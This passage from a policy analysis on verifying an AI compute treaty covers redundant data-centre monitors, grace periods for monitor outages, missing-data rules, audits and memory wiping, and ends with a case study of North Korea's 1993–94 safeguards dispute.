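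For chips, a camera and a seal make a reasonable pair, since smoke or a failed lamp can blind the camera without affecting the seal. For computing, the pair could be a network tap and a limit on how much data groups of chips can exchange. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, such limits use only the amount and rate of communication, whereas taps typically collect the content. MIRI, which published Cankaya's draft, reports experiments in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference. It also notes that Ulyssean (2025) and Amodo (2026) have built prototype taps, though these are simpler than the full design of Cankaya and colleagues.

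### Devices that each side trusts

Rival states would not trust each other's electronics, so a treaty would need some duplication even if nothing ever broke. Cankaya wants each tap to consist of several minimal devices that come from different supply chains and check one another's hashes. A fibre splitter, essentially two strands of glass fused together, then sends the same output to both governments. The monitored state recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap is sending nothing else. Both sides can inspect a splitter with a microscope, or replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

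Two taps are enough to find out which one is faulty, provided that the operator has kept the original data. If the taps report different hashes for the same traffic, the monitored state can produce that data, and the tap whose hash matches it was right, because nobody can feasibly invent data to fit a wrong hash.

Cankaya's draft calls for at least three computers to examine the evidence, one trusted by the monitored state, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party, with separately sourced parts and little shared code. They receive identical inputs, and any disagreement between their outputs blocks the release and starts an investigation.

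Three computers that must all agree are less available than one. If each is down 1% of the time, the group is down almost 3% of the time. A majority vote would avoid the extra downtime, but the inspectorate's and third party's machines could then release the monitored state's secrets without its machine's approval.

A week-long outage in the evaluation room does little harm, because the hashes and the original data stay in storage and the inspectorate can ask its questions the week after. A failed tap is much worse, because traffic that passes without being hashed leaves nothing to check the operator's records against. Spare parts should therefore go to the taps first.

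*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a somewhat different design in which all traffic passes through an interlock, the inspectorate's device for recording commitments to the encrypted data. If the traffic has no other route, a broken interlock would presumably stop it. No traffic would go unrecorded, but the operator's customers would lose service, so the operator would have its own reason to want a spare.

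Cankaya's draft does not settle how to power the taps securely, or how to raise an alarm when the devices disagree over a channel that a hostile state could not interfere with.

### Batteries and local storage

Batteries and memory are cheap ways to remove shared causes of failure. Sandia's slides list an uninterruptible power supply, storage, redundancy and automatic health checks as possible parts of the system that collects data from unattended monitors.

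Electronic seals can run for years without outside power. An older model ran for 18 months on two lithium batteries, its successor for three years, and a newer radio-linked seal for four to five. In 1998 the IAEA asked for seals that would keep 1,000 time-stamped events in memory that survives a loss of power. If the plant's electricity and network both fail, such a seal still records when someone opens it, and the inspectorate can read the record later. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, systems that transmit data remotely also use their internal recording as a backup. A broken link therefore delays the data without losing it.

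A tap would need more memory. A fully loaded link of 10 gigabits per second carries about 108 terabytes a day. With one 32-byte hash for every 1,500-byte packet, the hashes would take up 2.3 terabytes a day. If each hash covered 100 packets, they would take up 23 gigabytes a day, and one disk could hold 100 days of them, the storage time discussed at the Brookhaven workshop. Cankaya leaves the parties to agree on the number of packets per hash.

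Late delivery is a particular problem for Cankaya's taps, which send no timestamps because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side notes when a hash arrives. If a link fails for two days and the tap then sends everything it has saved, the inspectorate knows what crossed the cable, and perhaps in which order, but not when. One remedy might be to put the inspectorate's own receiver, with its own clock, inside the building, and the draft raises the idea of placing the verifier's equipment there. The draft also suggests that taps sign summaries of the whole sequence of hashes, which would protect against the monitored state dropping some on the way.

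How much battery backup a monitor needs depends on what it is meant to detect. If a power cut stops both a current sensor and the chips it measures, the sensor misses no computing. Powering the sensor from the same circuit as the chips would help, because nobody could then switch off one without the other. But someone could still remove chips from the building during a power cut, so cameras and seals need batteries that outlast it.

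### What the test-ban network expects of its stations

The test-ban network is the best example of a treaty system with explicit targets for data delivery. Its stations use four technologies to detect ground shaking, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO (2015) says that stations must deliver 95% to 98% of their data, depending on station type, and that the communications system linking them must reach 99.5%. *Enhancing Operational Excellence*, a poster about training station operators, gives the targets as 98% in general and 95% for radionuclide stations, and connects them to the operators' contracts.

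A target of 98% allows a station to be missing for about seven days a year. No part of the network met that target in 2014, according to figures in *Operation of International Monitoring System Network* (Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues, 2015). The last column converts the paper's percentages into days.

| Stations | Target | Achieved in 2014 | Days a year without usable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrasound (low sound in the air) | 98% | 97.7% | 8 |
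| Primary seismic | 98% | 95.7% | 16 |
| Hydroacoustic (sound in the oceans) | 98% | 88.8% | 41 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 98% | 86.1% | 51 |
| Radionuclide, particles | 95% | 83.0% | 62 |
| Radionuclide, noble gases | 95% | 75.1% | 91 |

Since 2013 the test-ban organisation has not counted data from a seismic or acoustic sensor if the sensor gave no input or its signal consisted of constant values. Data from radionuclide stations count only if analysts have also reviewed and categorised them. An AI treaty should copy these rules, because a camera with tape over its lens can transmit without interruption all year. The IAEA's 99.9% figure is based on failures per use, which is a different measure, so it is no reason to think that the test-ban stations are badly run.

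The network can tolerate this much downtime because its stations overlap. Suppose an explosion is within range of ten primary seismic stations and analysts need at least three to locate it. If each station works 95.7% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that fewer than three are working is below one in a billion. Radioactive gas is harder to detect reliably. If the cloud reaches only three noble-gas stations, each working 75% of the time, the chance that all three are down is about 1.6%. The assumption of independence is again the weak point, since one government can cut off data from all the stations on its territory, as Russia appeared to do with several in 2019.

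Sensors outside a data centre can do little to back up the ones inside. Seismic stations in other countries can detect an explosion, and the host cannot reach them, but the current in a server's cable can be measured only at the cable. An inspectorate might monitor the site's total power draw or cooling from outside, which would show that the building was busy but probably not what it was computing. The spare monitors therefore have to be inside the data centre, and each monitor has to be more reliable than a seismic station.

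### What the extra devices cost

Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the materials for a set of enclosures, sensors, jamming equipment and unannounced inspections would cost under 1% as much as the cluster. If the 100,000 chips at the illustrative site cost $40,000 each with their share of the servers and network (an assumed figure), the cluster costs $4 billion and 1% is $40 million. Tripling everything would bring the cost to as much as 3%, above Cankaya's ideal but well below the 10% limit. The estimate covers only materials for defences against smuggled signals, so the taps and the staff would cost extra.

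Repairs may be a bigger problem than money. If the site had 3,000 monitors instead of 1,000, the expected breakdowns would rise from 200 to 600 a year, or about one every 15 hours. Each repair would give the host a chance to tamper with the equipment and the visitor a chance to look around the site. Plant operators already have concerns about the IAEA's equipment. Sandia's slides mention the fear that remote access to the monitors could open a way into the plant's other systems.

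Sharing a device reduces the intrusion. The slides describe a camera with four separate channels, each with its own triggers and picture interval, so that several partners can each own a set of pictures. Both governments could then watch a door with one camera. But the channels share a lens and housing, so the camera counts as only one monitor for redundancy.

More devices also mean more alarms unless a vote among the devices filters them. The next table gives the false alarms at the illustrative site if each monitor has a 0.1% chance of raising one each day.

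| Arrangement | False alarms a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 single monitors | 365 |
| 1,000 groups of three, any one alarms | 1,094 |
| 1,000 groups of three, two must alarm, independent errors | 1 |
| The same, but a tenth of false alarms strike all three | 37 |

Even the last row is a tenfold improvement over single monitors, and the reviewers would have time to examine 37 alarms properly. For cameras and seals, I would guess that the improvement is not worth 2,000 extra devices, because a second device of a different kind provides most of the benefit.

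### A minimum standard for the illustrative site

The standard below is illustrative, and no treaty or agency has adopted it. It arranges the same 1,000 monitors in 500 pairs, each covering one door, cage, cable or power line.

| What the pair guards | Minimum arrangement | If the two devices differ |
|---|---|---|
| Doors and cages | A camera and an electronic seal from different makers, with separate recorders | Either alert goes to technical review |
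| Outside data links | Two taps from different supply chains | The stored original data show which tap was right |
| Power lines | One current sensor on a row of servers and one further up the line, of different makes | A total that does not add up goes to technical review |

The evaluation room is extra, with three computers that must all agree. Four further conditions apply to every pair:

- Each device delivers usable data at least 98% of the time, counted as strictly as in the test-ban network.
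- Cameras, seals and taps have 72 hours of battery power, enough to cover the three days assumed earlier for a repair, and 100 days of storage.
- Technicians never update or service both devices of a pair in the same week.
- No single breaker, switch or cabinet can disable both devices. The inspectorate tests this before the treaty takes effect by switching things off and seeing what goes dark.

At 98% uptime, about 20 of the 1,000 devices would be offline at any moment. If a tenth of outages affected both devices in a pair, slightly more than one of the 500 pairs would be fully offline on average. To keep the average below one, shared outages would have to stay under about 8% of the total. The inspectorate can check its outage log to see whether they do. If both devices in a pair fail together too often, it should look for the common cause before ordering more monitors.

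## How long may a monitor stay dark, and what must fill the gap?

Even with paired monitors, roughly one door, cable or power line at the illustrative site would be unmonitored at any moment, and one fault in a shared recorder could leave many more unmonitored. A treaty therefore needs a *grace period*, the time it allows for restoring a monitor before consequences follow. The length of this period should depend on what the monitored state could do before the monitor works again. A round number copied from another agreement, such as 30 days, could be too long, because 100,000 modern chips could train a very large model in that time.

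### What the chips could do

The amount of computing that a group of chips can do during a gap is

operations = number of chips × effective operations per second × time

A chip's effective rate is lower than its advertised peak because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵, the site's 100,000 chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹. They reach 10²⁵ operations in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, and 10²⁶ in about 29 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

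Most outages would leave far fewer chips without cover, which changes the answer completely.

| Chips without cover | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the whole site) | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 (one hall) | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 (a few rows) | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 400 (one locked cage) | 2 years | 20 years |

A single deadline for every monitor would be too strict for the cage or too loose for the site. It would also go out of date, since chips twice as fast would halve all the times in the table. The parties could instead agree on how much unmonitored computing they will tolerate, and set each deadline by dividing that amount by the combined speed of the chips left unmonitored. If they tolerated 10²⁴ operations per outage, a tenth of the lower threshold, the deadline would be seven hours for the whole site and 69 hours for a hall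 of 10,000 chips.

A compute treaty would need a grace period for long outages and a yearly limit on the total length of short ones. A limit on each outage is not enough because training software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, so a run can stop when the monitors return and resume when they fail again. Twelve outages of six hours would give a cheater as much computing as one outage of three days. The IAEA makes a similar distinction between *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, and *protracted diversion*, in which it takes smaller amounts that add up to one.

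The uptime of individual devices can't replace that total. The standard suggested earlier, 98% for each device, allows 175 hours of downtime a year. If every device were down for the same 175 hours, the site could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations unobserved, but if the outages were scattered and a working partner device covered each one, there would be no gap. The inspectorate would therefore have to add up the chip-hours that no monitor covered. At the assumed speed, 10²⁵ operations take 6.9 million chip-hours.

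### Cables and doors

Some violations take much less time than training. If the weights of a forbidden model (the numbers it learned in training) occupy one terabyte, a cable that carries 10 gigabits a second can move them out of the building in about 13 minutes. A repair crew can't fix a tap that quickly, so if both taps on a link fail, the link should close at once or its traffic should move to a link with a working tap.

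Monitors on doors fall somewhere in between. If a crew carried out one eight-chip server every ten minutes, it could remove almost 3,500 chips in 72 hours. Inspectors could discover that loss later by recounting the chips, but a recount wouldn't reveal that a model had been sent out through a cable. The recount has to follow quickly, because the chips could be working elsewhere within days.

The evaluation room can wait, because its evidence stays in storage.

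### How the IAEA set its clocks

Nuclear inspectors had to decide how often to visit a plant, which is much like deciding how long they can go without evidence. The agency began with the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate pessimistically assumes that the state already has every necessary facility, has tested its processes on substitute materials, and has built the rest of the weapon. It leaves out the time for transport to the conversion plant and for final assembly.

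Cochran reproduces the goals that the agency's older glossary set for detecting an abrupt diversion. They appear here beside the conversion times, which are unchanged in the 2022 edition.

| Material | Conversion time | Older goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
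| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran objected that a state could finish the parts of a bomb before inspectors were due to notice the missing metal, because the detection goal in the top two rows is longer than the conversion time. He tested the conversion time of 7–10 days against wartime history. By his estimate, Oak Ridge had not produced enough uranium for the Hiroshima bomb before 14 July 1945, and the last finished parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Allowing two days for shipment to Los Alamos, he concluded that the laboratory made the last parts in nine days or less.

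He also thought that even a goal as short as the conversion time would leave governments too little time to act. The IAEA's staff would have to report to the agency's board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before any diplomatic pressure could begin. He therefore recommended that states without nuclear weapons not possess a bomb's worth of such material.

The equivalent for computing would be to make the dangerous result take longer. If the site's chips could only work together in groups of 10,000, no single run could reach 10²⁵ operations in less than 29 days, and inspectors would have time to respond. MIRI has tested limits on communication between groups of chips, and these could serve this purpose if they kept working while the monitors were down.

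In *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, Roberts (2012) found that the IAEA rarely met its timeliness goals and lacked the resources for many more inspections. Yet it appeared to have formally met those goals in the four most prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity he considered, and it detected a violation in only one, North Korea. Presumably the goals applied to declared plants while the important work happened elsewhere. Roberts describes a move away from goals for each facility and towards judging each state as a whole. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still uses detection time to plan how often inspectors act, but its chapter on safeguards concepts has no separate entry for the three goals.

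An AI treaty could start from the same pessimistic assumptions. The calculation above already assumes that the monitored state has its data and software ready and begins a forbidden run the moment the monitors stop. The older IAEA glossary allowed longer goals in states where the agency had concluded that no undeclared nuclear material existed. A compute treaty might likewise relax its deadlines where inspectors were confident that a state had no secret data centre where it could continue the work. That confidence would be hard to gain, because monitors in declared buildings provide no evidence about secret ones.

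### Leaving time to respond

If the limit is 10²⁵ operations, the whole site could reach it in 69 hours. The grace period has to be shorter, because inspectors need time to arrive. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires at least 24 hours' notice before inspectors on an ordinary inspection reach the country's point of entry. With the same notice period, plus an assumed hour to detect the outage and an assumed 12 hours of travel inside the country, inspectors would need 37 of the 69 hours. The decision to send them would have to come within 33 hours of the failure.

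The three days that earlier sections allowed for an ordinary repair are therefore too long for a site-wide failure. Batteries would postpone the start of the gap, and inspectors living nearby would shorten the response. A treaty could also keep inspectors' visas and entry permits valid in advance, which would eliminate the 24-hour delay.

A power cut does not count toward the time a monitor may stay dark if the current sensors share a circuit with the chips, as suggested earlier, because the chips must have stopped too.

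### Trackers on fishing boats

Fishing authorities have rules for when a monitor fails in the hands of the person it monitors. Boats carry satellite trackers so that the authorities can see whether they enter closed waters. The EU's 2011 rule, *Technical failure or non-functioning of the satellite-tracking device*, required the master of a boat with a dead tracker to report its position every four hours. The United Kingdom kept an adapted version after leaving the EU. *General conditions for access to waters and resources* requires officials to enter the manual positions in the same database as the automatic ones, marked to distinguish them. A British boat whose tracker has failed may not leave port again until the tracker fully works.

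Under the EU rule on *Non-receipt of data*, authorities that received nothing for 12 hours also had to notify the master or operator. If this happened more than three times in a calendar year, the authorities had to have the tracker thoroughly checked and investigate whether someone had tampered with it.

These EU provisions have since been replaced. Ireland's sea-fisheries authority, SFPA, announced that new regulations would repeal most of the 2011 regulation from 10 January 2026. The current regulation still covers failed trackers and missing positions, according to its recitals on EUR-Lex.

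The port rule is useful for data centres. A boat whose monitor fails at sea may finish its trip under a substitute check, but it can't start another. Likewise, an operator could finish a declared job while a current sensor is down, but not start a large new job on those chips until the sensor works. The declared job would need a fixed end date, because a training run can last for months, unlike most fishing trips.

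The four-hour reports are a weaker precedent, because they come from the master, whom the tracker exists to check. Between two reports, a boat travelling at 10 knots can also go 20 nautical miles into a closed area and return. An operator's own log of what its chips did would likewise come from the party being checked, though it would at least commit the operator to an account that inspectors could test later.

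The limit of three failures a year makes sense for a single device. A monitor that breaks on average once in five years has a tiny chance of breaking four times in one year, and among 1,000 such monitors this would happen about once in 18 years. But of the 50 weak monitors imagined earlier, which each fail twice a year on average, about seven would exceed the limit every year without any interference. Four failures in a year therefore justify replacing the device and examining the old one, but they are weak grounds for accusing anyone.

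### What must happen while a monitor is down

*Interim measures* are substitute checks or limits that apply until a monitor works again. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for them at sites where international inspectors have installed instruments. If an event that could affect the monitoring system occurs, "or may occur", the inspected state must immediately notify the Technical Secretariat, whose staff carry out inspections. The state must then work with the Secretariat to restore the system and, if necessary, set up interim measures, both as soon as possible.

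The words "or may occur" cover planned events. A data centre operator who intends to switch off a transformer on Sunday would have to say so beforehand, and the inspectorate could bring a spare battery or send someone to stand at the door. The duty applies to both accidents and deliberate acts, so the state can't delay its notice until it has found the cause.

The Convention also requires the Secretariat, if the monitoring system shows an anomaly, to try immediately to determine whether a malfunction or activities at the site caused it. If that fails, the Secretariat must find out what happened, with an immediate inspection if necessary, and the state must help. The clause sets no numerical deadline. "As soon as possible" may be adequate for a plant that destroys old shells over several years, but a state could stretch it well past 69 hours.

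Another provision entitles inspectors at chemical weapons destruction plants to use the operator's own process instruments after inspecting and testing them. Data centres already meter their electricity and cooling. If inspectors had tested those meters before a current sensor failed, the meter readings could replace the sensor's for a while, although the monitored state would control both the meters and their data.

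The next table applies these ideas to the illustrative site. The deadlines are examples, and no treaty contains them.

| What has lost cover | Interim measure | Deadline for restoring cover |
|---|---|---|
| An outside data link | The link closes, or its traffic moves to a link with a working tap | Before the link reopens |
| A door or cage | A new seal, a portable camera, or a guard from each side | 72 hours, then a recount |
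| Power lines to 1,000 chips | Readings from the operator's meters, and no large new jobs | 14 days (5 × 10²³ operations) |
| Every power line at the site | Inspectors leave for the site at once, and no large new jobs start | 24 hours (3.5 × 10²⁴ operations) |

If a power-line monitor isn't working by its deadline, the operator would switch off the affected chips until it is, much as the boat stays in port. Inspectors could check this by putting a battery-powered electronic seal on the open circuit breaker. Whether missing a deadline also breaches the treaty is a separate legal question.

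If a chip earns $2 an hour (an assumed price), switching off 1,000 chips costs the operator $48,000 a day, and switching off the whole site costs $4.8 million a day. The larger objection to a shutdown is that the operator's customers, perhaps including hospitals, would lose services they had paid for. A treaty could reduce the harm by letting the operator move that work to another monitored site, but that site would need spare capacity. Without it, an inspectorate might hesitate to enforce the rule when it was needed.

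### Charging for missing hours

Another approach lets the equipment keep running and assumes the worst about the missing hours. The US sulphur dioxide programme does this with power plants, which must hold an allowance for each ton they emit. Instruments in the plants' chimneys measure sulphur dioxide and other pollutants continuously. When an instrument fails, the plant must still report a number for every hour.

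eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the federal text as of August 2026, sets out which number to use. It depends on the length of the outage and on the monitor's *availability*, here the share of the plant's operating hours for which there are valid data. The last column gives the value that a plant would have to report for an outage of 30 hours, in an invented example. The readings just before and after the outage average 300 parts per million, the 90th and 95th percentiles of recent readings are 400 and 430, the highest is 500, and the highest the plant could ever produce is 900.

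| Availability | Short outage | Longer outage | Example, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | The higher of that average and the 90th percentile of the last 720 monitored hours | 400 |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | The higher of that average and the 95th percentile | 430 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 monitored hours | The same | 500 |
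| Below 80% | Highest value the plant could produce | The same | 900 |

The rule has little effect on an honest plant with a reliable monitor, but a plant that neglects its monitor has to buy allowances for pollution it probably never emitted. The substitute values in these paragraphs do not depend on why the monitor failed, so there is one less reason to argue about the cause.

This system gives plants a reason to keep spare instruments. Under eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, a plant calculates availability over its last 8,760 operating hours, a full year of running, and hours recorded by a certified backup monitor count as available. A plant may also use a lower substitute value if it can show that its pollution-control equipment was working properly during the outage.

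The rule for short outages can be gamed. A plant that expected its monitor to be down for eight hours could burn cleaner fuel in the hour before and the hour after, and so report a low average for the hours in between. A plant manager may have little to gain from this, but a state hiding a training run would gain a lot by running only its declared work just before and after the outage.

The thresholds would also need to change. Availability of 95% allows 438 missing hours a year, enough for the illustrative site to perform 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

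### Counting dark hours as full use

A compute treaty could avoid the short-outage problem by treating every chip without cover as if it were running restricted work at full capacity from the first minute. Suppose the treaty lets a site spend 20% of its computing on research into more capable AI, the share in Dean and Larsen's worked example. If the site can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations a year, its quota is 2.5 × 10²⁶. If the whole site lost cover for 72 hours, the inspectorate would subtract about 10²⁵ operations, or 4% of the year's quota. That is five times what the site would normally have spent on research in those hours.

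Ordinary faults would use up much less of the quota. If 1,000 chips lost cover for three days, the charge would be 0.04% of the quota. In the paired arrangement, slightly more than one pair in 500 would be fully dark on average. If the pairs covered equal shares of the chips, the charges would add up to a little over 1% of the quota each year, and a reserve of a few percent would absorb them.

The parties would have to define "fully busy". The assumed rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second is an estimate, and an operator might get more out of the chips. At the peak rate of 10¹⁵, the 72-hour outage would use up 10% of the quota. Following the emissions rules, the treaty could count dark hours at the lower rate while outages are rare and at the peak rate once the year's total has grown. It could also count less where there is independent evidence of lower use. If a meter outside the building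 showed that a hall drew a tenth of its usual power, for example, the hall's chips could not have been working at full speed.

Since the charge against the quota would be the same whether the failure was accidental or staged, the state would gain little by arguing about the cause. But this approach works only for rules about quantity. A treaty might also forbid a certain kind of training or require approval before a model goes into use, and a charge against a quota would not remedy a violation of those rules.

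Even if dark hours count as full use against the site's research quota of 1,752 hours, a state willing to give up all its declared research could keep its monitors dark for 73 days a year. In that time it could train a model of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations unobserved and stay within the quota. The treaty therefore still needs the deadlines and the yearly limit on dark hours. If it also caps the size of a single training run, the inspectorate should add up all the dark hours as if they belonged to one run, because checkpoints would let the operator continue training from one outage to the next.

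### Opening the stored records

Once the monitor is working again, the inspectorate can try to find out what happened during the gap, though how much it can learn depends on which monitors kept running. Suppose the current sensors failed for 72 hours but the network taps kept sending hashes. The operator first declares what each group of chips did during those hours. In the evaluation room, the inspectorate then re-runs the work behind a random sample of the hashes from that period and checks whether the confirmed work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time.

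As with the random challenges described earlier, the amount of work at the site does not affect the number of checks needed. If *n* random checks all come out clean, then with 95% confidence the share of false records is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*

The middle column below comes from Cankaya's draft. The last column converts each share into operations for a 72-hour site-wide gap, assuming every record represents the same amount of computing.

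| Clean random checks | False share is at most (95% confidence) | Largest hidden amount in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3 × 10²³ operations |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3 × 10²² |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 × 10²² |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 × 10²¹ |

If 3,000 checks find no false records, anything the operator hid among its records probably amounts to about a thousandth of 10²⁵ operations. If more than 0.1% of the records were false, at least 95 out of 100 such audits would find a false one.

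All 3,000 checks have to come from the 72-hour gap. If the inspectorate spread them over a 30-day month, only about 300 would fall in the gap, and the limit for those hours would be 1% instead of 0.1%.

The checks also need a low false-positive rate. If re-running honest work gives a false mismatch once in 10,000 checks, an audit of 3,000 has a 26% chance of producing at least one. If the inspectorate can explain the mismatch, it keeps its 0.1% limit. If it can't, the limit rises to about 0.16%, which is still tolerable. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the inspectorate would have around 30 mismatches to explain and would need a better test.

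If the monitored state would not accept re-running in an evaluation room, it could prove mathematically that its records are correct. Cankaya's draft uses a published measurement of about 803 GPU-seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 28 GPUs could produce 3,000 proofs in a day. The draft extrapolates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much compute per proof. If that holds, closing a gap with 3,000 proofs would occupy 280 GPUs for one day, only 0.28% of the site.

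### What sampling cannot recover

Random checks limit the share of false entries among existing records, but they cannot detect work that left no record. If the taps were also down, the inspectorate would have only the operator's own logs.

Those logs could pass every check and still be misleading. An operator might spend three days on a forbidden training run, then spend the following weeks generating three days' worth of plausible customer replies and backdating them to the gap. Each reply would be a genuine output of the declared model, so re-running the model would reproduce it. The forgery would use as much computing as the work it imitated, but a state with a secret data centre might be able to supply that. A hash of the logs that reached the inspectorate during the gap would rule this out, because it would commit the operator to their contents at the time.

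Even a perfect record leaves small violations undetected. Cankaya's draft supposes that a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day, so the illustrative site would answer about 8.5 billion, of which 0.1% is 8.5 million. That number of replies hardly matters for a cap on training compute, but it could be the whole violation of a ban on using AI in covert influence campaigns.

If a model's weights leave the site over a cable with no working tap, no audit can undo the transfer. The inspectorate may learn that data left, and perhaps how much, but the other state will have the weights and can copy them. The cable therefore needs a shorter deadline for restoring monitoring than any other part of the site.

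### Wiping the memory

Cankaya's draft describes how inspectors can destroy a forbidden model still in the building without finding it, by completely filling the site's memory and disks with random data. The data must be impossible to compress, or the operator could store it in less space and keep the hidden model in the remainder. The inspectorate then asks for randomly chosen pieces of the data. Each answer must arrive too fast for the machine to have fetched it from somewhere else, unless inspectors have first disconnected the machine from the others.

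According to the draft, filling the working memory of a *pod*, a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. If every pod did this at once and it took six hours, the site would lose 0.07% of its computing time for the year.

Here 3,000 checks would be far too few. If the site's 12,500 servers have 30 terabytes of storage each (an assumed figure), a hidden one-terabyte model would occupy one part in 375,000 of the total, and 3,000 random requests would have less than a 1% chance of hitting it. To find it with 95% confidence, the inspectorate would need about 1.1 million requests, or 90 per server. Software can do this easily, but the 0.1% figure from an audit of records should not be carried over to a search for one file.

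The operator must store its legitimate data elsewhere in the meantime, and a hidden checkpoint could leave and return with them. Inspectors could let the operator reload only files that were hashed before the gap or that the audit has since confirmed. For an operator with millions of customer files, this would probably be the slowest and most disputed part of the recovery.

Wiping is most useful against a state that hopes to continue a run through several outages, because the state would have to restart the run each time unless it had saved a checkpoint elsewhere. A treaty could require a site-wide wipe only after gaps in which the unmonitored chips could have performed more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, rather than after every camera failure.

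### Establishing a new baseline

Restoring a camera at the doors does not restore continuity of knowledge. The inspectors must count the chips again, and they can vouch for the site from that count onward. If a team can check 400 serial numbers a day, as assumed earlier for the locked cage, counting all 100,000 chips would take 250 team-days. Checking a random sample of 3,000 would take seven and a half. If every sampled chip is present, the inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 100 chips are missing from the site. Those 100 chips would need eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

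The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion includes borrowing material from another plant for an inspection and replacing missing items with dummies. A state could do both with servers, so a chip count can be wrong. Inspectors should therefore sample neighbouring data centres on the same day and make each chosen chip run a short test that a dummy or an older model would fail.

The monitors also need new reference data. Each new seal has its own number, the cameras may have a slightly different view, and a replacement current sensor must be calibrated on recordings of permitted work. A state could run forbidden work during the calibration so that the sensor later classifies it as normal. The inspectors should therefore choose the work to be recorded themselves, re-run a sample of it, and then run known training to confirm that the alarm goes off.

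The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a practical way to store the results, since it lets inspectors leave a sealed container at each site with photographs, plans and other information for later visits. In a data centre, the container could hold the list of serial numbers, pictures of the cabling and the sensor recordings. The monitored state's secrets would stay in the building, and after the next outage a new team could compare its findings with the previous team's.

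## Have states used monitoring failures as cover?

Inspectors can recount chips and recalibrate sensors only if the monitored state lets them back in. In four well-documented cases, a state kept inspectors from their equipment or gave an explanation for its loss that they doubted. Most of the lost monitoring resulted from decisions states made openly. Some failures remain unexplained, and nobody has publicly proved that a state staged any of them.

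### North Korea, 1993–94

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. The inspectors' findings soon conflicted with what the country had declared, and in February 1993 the agency asked to see two more sites where it expected to find nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to accept inspections. It suspended that decision in June.

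Meanwhile, the agency's cameras at a small reactor and at the Radiochemical Laboratory, a plant that could separate plutonium from spent fuel, needed servicing. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) lists the messages that followed. In April the agency wrote that some of its equipment needed maintenance and replacement, and a North Korean minister replied that his country had never rejected maintenance visits. A team serviced the devices in May. In August North Korea said it would accept inspectors only to change tapes and batteries, and the inspectors left on 10 August with part of their work undone. The next inspection began on 3 March 1994.

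The cameras belonged to the MIVS system, which could run for 90 days on a set of tapes. The May and August visits were 81 days apart, within that limit, but the next visit came 205 days later. If the cameras took pictures at the usual rate, they ran out of tape in early November and recorded nothing for almost four months, without any fault or tampering.

Instead of blaming the equipment, North Korea argued that it owed the IAEA no more than "continuity of safeguards" because it had only suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its foreign ministry's memorandum, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 20 April 1994 received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), listed more than 50 seals and six cameras at the two plants. It also quoted an IAEA spokesman as saying in December 1993 that the failure of one device did not interrupt continuity, because others backed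 it up. That same month, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, told its board that the safeguards no longer provided "any meaningful assurance" of peaceful use.

In March 1994, inspectors found that surveillance at the laboratory had lapsed at times since February 1993 and that some seals had broken. They asked to take smear samples by wiping surfaces around the laboratory's glove boxes to pick up traces of material. North Korea acknowledged, in the IAEA's *Communications dated 18 and 19 March 1994 received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), that the inspectors had asked because a camera had run out of tape and seals there had broken. But it refused because the two sides still disagreed about earlier samples from the same place, and instead offered samples of a tracer liquid that inspectors had left in three tanks.

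North Korea had a point that new smears could have reopened the dispute over its original declaration, which both sides had kept out of this inspection. But to keep inspectors away from a tank with intact seals, it also cited a clause of the agreement that permitted samples wherever seals had broken. Yet the same clause seems to have entitled the inspectors to samples from the glove boxes.

North Korea later allowed some of the measures it had blocked, as a "special exception". According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), radiation measurements and the first sample results did not indicate that the plant had reprocessed recently irradiated fuel. Physical traces therefore provided much of the information that the cameras had failed to record.

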